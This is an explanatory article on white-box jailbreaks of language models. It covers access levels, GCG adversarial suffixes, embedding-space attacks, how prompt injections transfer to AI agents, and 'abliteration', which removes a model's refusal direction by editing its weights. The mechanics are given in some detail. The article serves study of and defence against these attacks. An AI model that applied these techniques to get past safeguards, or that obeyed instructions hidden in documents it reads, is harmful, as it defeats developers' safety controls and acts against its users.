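# White-box jailbreaks of AI models and the debate over publishing them

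## What an attacker can do at each level of access

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Most jailbreaks are oddly worded messages that anyone with a chat account can try. In a white-box jailbreak, the attacker has direct access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and can read or change what goes on inside it.

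Meta, Google and Alibaba all release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. An attack that is highly effective against a downloaded copy can be useless against a service, and much of the debate over publishing such attacks concerns this difference.

### From text to the next token

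A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text of n tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

A stack of layers sits in between. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes each layer as having one part that brings in information from elsewhere in the text and another that further transforms each token's numbers. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every text, while the weights stay the same. The top of the stack produces the logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all the results.

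For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might process a request for bomb-making instructions and produce logits of 5 for "Sorry", 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "The". The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The answer usually starts with "Sorry", and what follows is nearly always a refusal.

Someone with the weights can also work backward through the model's calculations to compute a gradient, which measures how a small change in an input or a weight would change a chosen quantity, such as the difference between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Sure".

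Where does the 93.6% come from? Mostly from a late stage of training. A model that has learned only from web text will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further on human preferences. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores steer the training. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the second model. For each request x it takes a preferred answer y₁ (here, a refusal) and a rejected answer y₂ (the harmful one), and adjusts the weights to lower this quantity:

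−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is usually a frozen copy of it from before training, β sets the strength of the push, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the frozen copy gives both answers a probability of 0.2, and β is 1. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the refusal to 0.4 and lowers that of the harmful answer to 0.1, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.22.

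The formula rewards a shift in the odds between two answers. It does not delete what the model learned about explosives, so someone who can alter the weights has a fair chance of shifting the odds back. Someone who can only type may also manage it, with a prompt unlike those in the training set. In a survey classifying 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that current models are far better than their predecessors at refusing plain harmful requests, but that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks.

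Many papers use "jailbreak" only for text inputs. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also use it for switching off neurons and editing activations. This broader definition fits white-box attacks better, because some of them leave the prompt unchanged.

### Threat models

To judge how serious an attack is, one must first specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written when researchers mostly attacked image classifiers, asked for the first three because, without a threat model, a claim that a defense works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

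The goal of a jailbreak is usually to get around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a system's outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST, calls this misuse enablement. What an attacker knows and can do depends on access. Papers most often leave out how much computation an attack needs, which can determine whether it is practical. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) treats the computing budget as a major limit on any realistic attacker, and cites an attack that took 513,000 model evaluations. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, count the arithmetic operations behind each attack, so that successful methods can be compared by how much computation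 they use.

A fraudster with a free chat account and one spare evening is a different threat model from a well-funded group with a copy of the weights, a rack of graphics processors and six months. A safeguard that works well against the fraudster can be useless against the group.

### Four levels of access

Researchers usually divide access into three levels. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an attacker can also read and change the model's weights and activations. Grey-box access is anything in between. For jailbreaks, it helps to split grey-box access in two, because seeing token probabilities and retraining a model are very different abilities.

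| Level | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can repeat unseen | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window (black-box) | The text of the answer | The attacker's own messages | Nothing on the service itself | Refusal training, safety classifiers, the operator's standing instructions, logs, account bans, updates |
| Programming interface with token probabilities (grey-box) | The answer, plus probabilities for candidate tokens | Messages and, where the operator allows it, standing instructions and sampling settings | Nothing, though a script can send requests by the thousand | As for the chat window, except any instructions the attacker may rewrite |
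| Fine-tuning service (grey-box) | Answers from the retrained model | The weights, indirectly, through the choice of training examples | Nothing: the operator receives the examples and runs the training | Classifiers, logs, bans, updates and checks on the examples; refusal training may weaken |
| Full weights (white-box) | Weights, activations, gradients, logits | All of it, including the program around the model | Everything | Only what is in the weights |

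A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, distinguish guards that check the prompt before the main model runs from guards that check the prompt and answer together afterwards. Checking afterwards catches more, since a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful answer, but by then the operator has already spent the computation to generate the answer. Standing instructions, or the system prompt, are text that an operator places before every conversation. Whoever runs the system holds the logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists serving records, prompts and traces of tool use among the things a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model.

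Fine-tuning, the third row, is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. On a commercial service, the customer supplies the examples but has no direct access to the weights. This still gives an attacker significantly more control than prompting does. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defense that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, and states that this defense cannot protect against fine-tuning or changes to a model's internals because neither goes through the prompt.

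A person's level of access depends on the system they use to reach a model, and only indirectly on the model itself. If a company hosts an open-weight model behind its own website, visitors to the site have black-box access, but they can also download the model and run it without the company's filters and logs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe interfaces through which outside testers could use some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations typically have black-box access, so the people who check a closed model often see no more of its internals than a customer does.

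Researchers define these labels differently, which causes confusion when people compare results. Charnock and colleagues classify access to token probabilities as grey-box, whereas Dashtbani and Dmitrienko classify it as black-box. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they know, so an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights counts as grey-box.

The meaning of "white-box" varies even more. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, the white-box attacker can use gradients to search for prompts but may not retrain the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let their attacker edit neurons and activations but also leave out fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so a defense that is "robust to white-box attacks" in either sense has not been tested against everything a person with the weights can do.

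### One refused request in two places

Suppose someone asks a closed service for a synthesis route to a nerve agent. The operator's system puts its standing instructions before the message, and a classifier checks the prompt. If the prompt passes, the model computes its logits, "Sorry" scores highest, and the model refuses. A second classifier may check the answer before the service returns it, and the service logs the exchange. The attacker learns only that this wording failed. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of defenses for such services, assumes the same kind of attacker, who cannot see the weights, the gradients, the hidden states or the workings of the safety classifier.

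The attacker rewords the request and tries again. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's refusal training, and the operator closes the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A classifier that stops 70% of the prompts that would have worked lowers the chance per attempt to 0.3% and the total to about 6%.

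These numbers are only illustrative, and they overstate the defender's chances. Attackers learn from failures and open new accounts, and a disguise that fools the model may well fool the classifier too. Filters also differ in quality. In a test by Cai and colleagues, one widely used open classifier, checking prompts alone, caught 71.6% of a set of machine-made jailbreaks. Still, the arithmetic shows that layers make each attempt less likely to work and bans limit the number of attempts. If a wording does get through, the operator may find it in the logs and change the system, so the same wording may fail a week later.

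If the attacker instead downloads an open-weight model and types the same request, the model is about as likely to refuse. But the attacker has no account that anyone can close, and can keep trying on a machine at home, where no one else logs the attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts will succeed is above 99.99%. The attacker can also read the logits to see how close a wording came, use gradients to look for a better one, edit the weights, or retrain the model on a few examples of compliance. An attack that works will keep working on that copy unless the attacker installs an update.

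Cai and colleagues write that guards placed before and after the model can weaken both black-box and white-box attacks. This holds only when a defender runs the system, since an attacker who runs it has no reason to turn the guards on.

A downloaded copy of a model has only the knowledge and safeguards contained in its weights. If the model never learned how to make a nerve agent, changing its refusals will not produce a working recipe. This is why some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models or remove it afterwards. A jailbreak can therefore succeed and still do little harm. The harm depends on uplift, which is what an attacker gains beyond the tools and information already available.

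### Two questions that papers often merge

A paper that reports a white-box attack may be studying how refusal works inside the model and how easily it breaks, or whether the attack threatens anybody's service. A 95% attack success rate (the share of attempts in a test that produce the forbidden output) can be excellent evidence about how easily refusal breaks but almost no evidence about whether a service is at risk.

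In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, accept two reasons for attack research, studying real-world vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and readers to judge it accordingly. Carlini and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, noting that stopping real spammers from fooling one particular filter requires a very different test from finding out the worst that a self-driving car's vision system can do.

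A customer using a closed service through a chat window cannot carry out an attack that requires editing the model's weights. If an attack produces text, that text might transfer, meaning that text developed on one model also works on another. It would still have to get past the service's classifiers and keep working after the next update.

A successful attack on a commercial service may reveal very little about the model inside it, because the service combines the model with filters and instructions, and the company can change any of these without notice. Rando and colleagues complain that these unannounced changes make results nearly impossible to reproduce. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues conclude that academics should stop trying to set records against proprietary systems and work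 on open models, where others can repeat the experiment.

### Why researchers assume a strong attacker

Security researchers have long assumed an attacker with more knowledge or access than a real one would have. The practice goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its entire design, as long as the key stays secret. The opposite approach, security through obscurity, works only until someone learns the design.

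Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning and gave two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A password passes both tests, but the weights of a large model do badly on the first, because the developer would have to train another model to replace them. How well the weights do on the second depends largely on what the service returns. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size.

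Random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker could find. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. A defense that holds against someone with full knowledge also holds against someone with less, but the reverse does not follow. Boreiko and colleagues give their attacker white-box access for this sort of reason, to get a lower-bound estimate of a model's safety.

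Attackers with gradients are not reliably the strongest against language models, as they were against image models, because text is made of discrete words and gradients are a poor guide to the effect of replacing one word with another. On ten small open-weight models, Boreiko and colleagues found that a random search without gradients succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 28% for the standard gradient method. Schwinn and colleagues add that human jailbreakers still outdo automated attacks. So a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. The large advantage of having the weights is being able to change the model.

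Critics object that research on white-box attacks does not reflect how real attackers work. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that defenders have sensibly put their effort elsewhere. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that many were carried out by academics or involved no malice. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model alone when in practice it is one part of a larger system. For language models, *Baseline Defenses* objects that someone attacking a commercial service cannot access the model's parameters or the moderation models around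 it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests seven models through text alone and calls this the realistic setting.

The critics are largely right about closed services, as long as the weights stay private. But much of their evidence comes from systems such as spam filters and malware detectors, whose owners had no reason to hand out copies, whereas developers of open-weight models give copies to everyone. Vassilev and colleagues write that the decision to release weights or keep them behind a service determines whether attackers control the model. For an open-weight model, any ordinary user with a good computer can be the white-box attacker that researchers assume under Kerckhoffs's principle.

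Whoever finds a working attack has to decide whom to tell. Such findings are dual use, meaning they help both people who want to repair a system and people who want to abuse it. Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw at once. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed time to fix the flaw. That waiting period makes obvious sense for a service, because its operator can change it overnight. With open weights, the developer can fix the next release but not the copies already on other people's machines.

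## Using gradients to find jailbreak prompts

Editing a downloaded model changes only that copy, but a jailbreak prompt found using one model can also work on others. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of small open models to write text that also jailbroke ChatGPT. They described their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

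GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request without changing the request itself. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, with word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. Before GCG, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, rewording a prompt until it worked, and attempts to automate this had mostly failed against chat models. With GCG, the attacker does the white-box step on their own computer, and using the resulting suffix requires only a chat account.

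### Scoring a suffix

An automatic search needs a score to compare attempts. GCG has the attacker choose an opening that agrees to the request, then scores each suffix by how likely it makes the model to start its reply with that opening. This helps because a model usually continues as it began, whether it is refusing or complying. Checking only whether the model gave a harmful answer would guide the search poorly, because every attempt would get the same result until one worked.

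The score, which researchers call the loss, is the negative log probability of the opening:

L = −log P(y₁, …, yₘ | request + suffix)

Here y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the chosen opening. The probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it.

The model in the earlier example gave "Sure" a probability of 4.7%. If the opening has three tokens, "Sure", "here" and "is", the model might give "here" 80% after producing "Sure", and then "is" 90%. The product is 3.4% and the loss is 3.39. If a suffix raises "Sure" to 60% and leaves the other two unchanged, the product rises to 43% and the loss falls to 0.84. The loss would be 0 if the opening were certain.

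Zou and colleagues scored each suffix on how likely it made an opening that repeats the subject of the request. They didn't score a complete harmful answer because a request can have many, and a suffix fitted to one particular text might not work on the next request. They didn't score only the first token because the wrong suffixes could then score well. For example, a suffix with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the request.

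The loss covers only the opening of the model's answer. A model can agree in its first sentence and refuse in its second, or agree and then write nonsense, so someone has to check the full answers before calling an attack a success.

### Narrowing the search

If the suffix has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer testing a billion suffixes every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶, a negligible fraction of the total.

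Changing one token at a time makes the problem smaller. Each suffix has roughly 640,000 neighbors (20 × 31,999) that differ from it in a single token. But finding the loss of each neighbor takes a separate run of the model, and the attacker needs to make many changes in sequence.

A token enters the model as a list of 32,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 that marks which token it is. Real text uses only zeros and ones, but the model's arithmetic also works with values like 0.01 or 0.99. An attacker with the weights can therefore calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the current token's 1 went down very slightly and another token's 0 went up. A single backward pass through the model gives an estimate of the effect of each of the 640,000 swaps.

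These estimates are rough because they are based on the effect of a tiny change, while a real swap goes all the way from 0 to 1. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process.

For example, suppose the loss is 3.39 and the gradient predicts that swaps A, B and C would lower it to 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9. The actual losses are 3.6, 2.8 and 3.3. Swap A had the lowest predicted loss but would raise the loss, so the search keeps B, which has the lowest actual loss.

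Most of GCG's method already existed in AutoPrompt, which also used gradients to shortlist swaps. At each step, AutoPrompt considered swaps at only one position in the suffix, while GCG considers them at every position. Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much this seemingly minor change mattered. With the same number of model runs per step, AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded on 35% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GCG's on 84%.

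A suffix fitted to one request may be useless for another. To find a universal one, the researchers added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for a single suffix that lowered the total. They could also add up losses across several models. They hoped that a suffix that had to work on several models would depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

### Results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested universal suffixes on 100 requests not used in the search. The success rate was 98% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes built separately for each request did worse on Llama 2, succeeding only 56% of the time.

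They then tried suffixes built on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, against five closed models, with 388 new requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People tend to quote the last column, where the attacker gets four tries at each request. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

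There is some doubt about what counted as harmful. Zou and colleagues describe their standard as a reasonable attempt at carrying out the request, with human judgment where necessary, but according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, they counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A rambling, useless answer could pass that test. Even so, the gap between the first column and the others is far too large for scoring errors alone to explain.

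The suffixes worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, perhaps because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers who attack image classifiers had long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues thought that the low success rates on newer models might therefore be misleading, and that a copy of Claude might have produced better attacks on Claude. They also noticed what seemed to be a content filter in front of Claude's chat interface, which would have stopped some requests before they reached the model. Still, some suffixes worked on models with no known connection to Vicuna. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that models trained on similar text may share weaknesses.

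Before publishing the paper and code, the researchers notified OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected the suffixes in the paper to stop working. An operator can block a known string in minutes, and gibberish is fairly easy to screen for, since few customers type it. But anyone with the code can make new suffixes. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, needed 471 minutes on a single consumer graphics card to produce a GCG suffix, and cut this to 195 minutes by dividing up the search better. If new suffixes still transfer, blocking individual ones is a temporary fix.

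### Skipping the words

The search over tokens is slow, and it is needed only because the attack must be text. Someone who runs the model can skip the search.

Before the first layer, the model converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 embeddings, but the layers can process any numbers. An embedding-space attack adjusts the numbers directly, following the gradient at every position at once. It doesn't need a shortlist of candidate tokens because it isn't choosing between tokens.

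If embeddings had just two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), the attack might find its lowest loss at (0.4, 0.7). No word has that embedding, and the loss at the nearest word, "dog", could be much higher.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used nearly the same loss as GCG and reached a 100% success rate on every chat model they attacked. Attacks took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with more than 22 minutes for GCG. Two of the models had gone through "circuit breaker" training, a defense that had held attack success rates to nearly zero in its developers' own tests. The scoring was generous, since the researchers checked the output 20 times during each search and counted any harmful answer as a success. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which they say is a common gap in this kind of research. But on the three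 models they tested this way, a single set of numbers fitted to half of the test requests also worked on 92% to 98% of the other half. Refusal training seems to be little obstacle to somebody with this kind of access.

The same attack can recover knowledge that a model has supposedly lost. Other researchers had fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter. It answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Under attack, and with 20 tries at each question, the fine-tuned version answered up to 30.9% correctly. The attack gave it no hints, so most of what it had apparently forgotten was still in the weights. This suggests that developers can't rely on the methods Schwinn and colleagues tested to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it.

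An embedding-space attack is far stronger than GCG on a downloaded model but useless against a closed service, even though both attacks start from the same access and aim for the same kind of opening in the model's reply. A closed service accepts only text and looks up the embeddings itself, so a customer can't submit the optimized numbers. Schwinn and colleagues tried converting them back into text by replacing each set of numbers with the nearest real token, but the attack stopped working. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) calls this loss of performance the projection gap.

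Cakar and colleagues sped up the search for jailbreak prompts by starting with blends of many tokens and gradually forcing each blend toward a single real one. Their search was 33 times as fast as standard GCG, but with the computing power they had available, larger models still resisted it. Schwinn and colleagues asked Llama 2 to write jailbreaks in ordinary language while it was under an embedding attack. The model refused without the attack, but during the attack it wrote prompts that succeeded on 43.6% of new requests, with 200 prompts for each request. The study tested only open-weight models, so it did not show whether such prompts would get past a commercial service.

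### Whether suffixes still transfer

Search methods have improved greatly since 2023. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents found white-box search algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones in tests on open-weight models. The agents did this mostly by recombining known ideas, and the researchers released the code.

A better search lowers the loss on the model the attacker has, but this may not help against other models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that as their search went on, success on closed models rose and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models kept dropping or leveled off. *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of defenses, describes a similar pattern between requests. Suffixes that closely fitted their original request worked on 46.3% of other requests, compared with 71.3% for suffixes that fitted poorly. The likely explanation is overfitting, in which the suffix picks up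 details late in the search that matter only for the models or request used in that search.

The most careful recent test of transfer concerns a different attack, prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who wants content that the model is supposed to withhold. An indirect prompt injection targets the user instead. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document for the user's AI agent to read and obey. The resulting action may be ordinary, such as sending an email or deleting a file, but it is harmful because the user never asked for it.

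In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection against AI agents. They tested attacks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and messaging service, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to find attack strings, then tried them on seven other models.

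| Model | Strings fitted to one task | Strings fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The strings found on Qwen3-4B kept roughly half of their effect on other Qwen models, even one nearly 60 times as large. They had almost no effect on models outside the Qwen family, with Gemini as a partial exception. Hofer and colleagues tested only cases in which the search had already succeeded on Qwen3-4B, which favored the attacker.

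Jailbreak suffixes built on one model do not always work on another in the same family. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes built on an open model stopped working once the model was lightly fine-tuned.

Jailbreak suffixes could well do better than 2% on the same models. Prompt injection is harder in one respect, since the agent has to call the right tool with the right details, whereas a jailbreak needs only text. When GPT-5 encountered an injected instruction, it often asked the user a clarifying question, which was enough to stop the attack. Hofer and colleagues also built their strings on a single model, and they acknowledge that using several, as Zou and colleagues did, might improve transfer.

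Tests of jailbreak suffixes themselves have had more mixed results. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix built on Vicuna, but success rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports effective transfer from Vicuna to newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates similar to or higher than those of the original GCG suffixes.

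Xiao and colleagues, who built suffixes on two open models, report success rates from about 42% to 68.5% on a Google model that their text calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and their tables call Gemini 2.5 Flash. The suffix may not be responsible for these rates, because the test prompt also told the model in plain words how to begin its answer, and they ran no comparison without the suffix. In the 2023 tests, an instruction of that sort raised GPT-4's rate from 8.0% to 13.1% with no suffix. One of the tables in Xiao and colleagues' paper also carries a note that its error figures are placeholders.

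Many researchers still test old models. *SALSA* (November 2026) trains a generator on known suffixes and argues that these suffixes reflect weaknesses common to many models. The only closed models it tests are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from the same period as the original GCG paper, is very weak evidence of a threat to current commercial products. The newest closed models in any of these suffix tests date from 2025, so even the better experiments provide only indirect evidence about the services of late 2026.

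### Readable jailbreaks and a practitioner's account

Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer between models better than gibberish does. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every earlier method the researchers tried on GPT-5 scored 0%, while their own best method, which works with the meaning of a prompt, scored 18.67%. They left out methods that need white-box access, so this was not a direct comparison with GCG. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed 40 simulated conversations word for word on closed models. The conversations had been found without gradients and had worked on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some also worked on the closed models, although the average success rates on two Claude models fell to 16.2% and 6.2%. The attacks transferred better in one direction than the other, since those found on small models often failed on the largest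 open one.

Hofer and colleagues saw the same difference in their tests. A method in which one AI model writes and revises attacks on another, using only the target's replies, succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG. On GPT-5, it succeeded nearly 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG strings. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution with Adam Gleave of the safety organization FAR.AI, the host describes the core jailbreak techniques as mostly social engineering and pressure, with scrambled characters and similar tricks adding only a little.

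Gradients may matter less to GCG than its name suggests, even on the attacker's own model. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient shortlist with random swaps, success on two of their four sets of tasks was about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient version. Boreiko and colleagues had also found that random search did better on small open models. The random version still needs the probabilities of particular tokens to measure each candidate's loss, but some closed services have revealed these to customers too.

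Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG paper and now runs the security company Gray Swan AI, gives a less reassuring account of transfer. More than 15,000 people have competed for prize money in the company's arena by breaking AI systems. According to the description of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Fredrikson talks about jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to frontier systems.

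Fredrikson has probably seen more attacks than any single paper covers, and companies do not publish every attack that works on their models. But the description gives no dates, success rates or model names. GPT-4 was a frontier system in 2023, so Fredrikson may be recalling the original GCG result. The jailbreaks could also have been readable, which would fit the other evidence reasonably well. The account is a good reason to keep testing, but it is weak evidence against Hofer and colleagues' measurements.

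A gibberish suffix built on one small open model is probably a minor threat to a leading closed service, even without counting the service's classifiers. That could change, and Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the gap will last as open models approach the frontier. If Zou and colleagues were right about Vicuna, the answer will depend partly on how heavily developers train open models on the outputs of closed ones.

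## Removing the refusal direction from a model

GCG searches for text that gets past a model's training without changing the model. Someone with the weights can instead change the part of the model that produces refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In all of them, a single direction in the activations largely determined whether the model refused. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

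### Finding the direction

A token's activations at a given layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the point in a particular direction raises some of the numbers and lowers others in fixed proportions.

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

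d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Dividing d by its length gives the refusal direction, r, which has a length of 1. Details that vary from request to request, such as the subject, mostly average out, leaving what the harmful requests have in common and the harmless ones lack.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the means were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives r = (1, 0). In this model, only the first number carries the refusal signal.

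To remove the direction from an activation x, the researchers subtracted the part of x that lies along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Multiplying the matching numbers in r and x and adding the results gives r·x, which measures how far x extends along r. For the activation (2.5, 4), r·x is 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The second number, which might carry the subject of the request, stays the same. Both means become (0, 1), so the average difference between harmful and harmless requests disappears.

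### Making the removal permanent

Removing the direction this way takes extra code that steps in every time the model runs. Editing the weights once has the same effect.

Each layer of a model adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which starts with the token's embedding. Later layers read from this total. If neither the embedding nor any layer's output contains anything along r, the total can't either. The edit therefore changes each weight matrix W that writes to the total:

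W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

This is the same subtraction as before, applied to the weights instead of the activations. The new matrix's output has no component along r for any input.

In the two-number example, the activation (2.5, 4) might be the sum of an embedding of (0.5, 1) and two layer outputs of (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 2). Editing the weights changes these to (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 2), which add up to (0, 4), the same result as before. In a real model, the later layers would also compute something slightly different because their inputs have changed, but their outputs would still have no component along r.

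The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run on standard software. Users of open models call this kind of edit abliteration. It requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) notes that thousands of models without refusals are already public.

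Unlike a GCG suffix, an edited copy gives an attacker nothing to try on a closed service.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the refusal direction on 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models wrote unsafe answers. The researchers scored refusal and safety separately because a model can stop refusing without writing anything harmful.

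They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding d to the activations while the models processed harmless requests, and the models refused those too. In the two-number example, adding (2, 0) to the harmless mean of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the harmful mean. Removing d could have stopped refusals just by breaking something that refusal depends on. Because adding d also causes refusals, the direction is much more likely to be part of the refusal mechanism.

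Edited copies of Llama 2 refused far more often with the model's default system prompt, which told it to be safe, than without it. This instruction offers little protection in practice, because whoever runs a downloaded model also writes the prompt.

The edited models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, where scores consistently fell. Arditi and colleagues presented their work as proof that such a direction exists, and did not claim to have found the best way to extract it or to know exactly what it represents.

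### Changing activations while the model runs

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations during each run, as in the original experiments. This requires control of both the machine and the program that run the model, because activations exist only while the model is running and the attacker must modify the program to intercept them.

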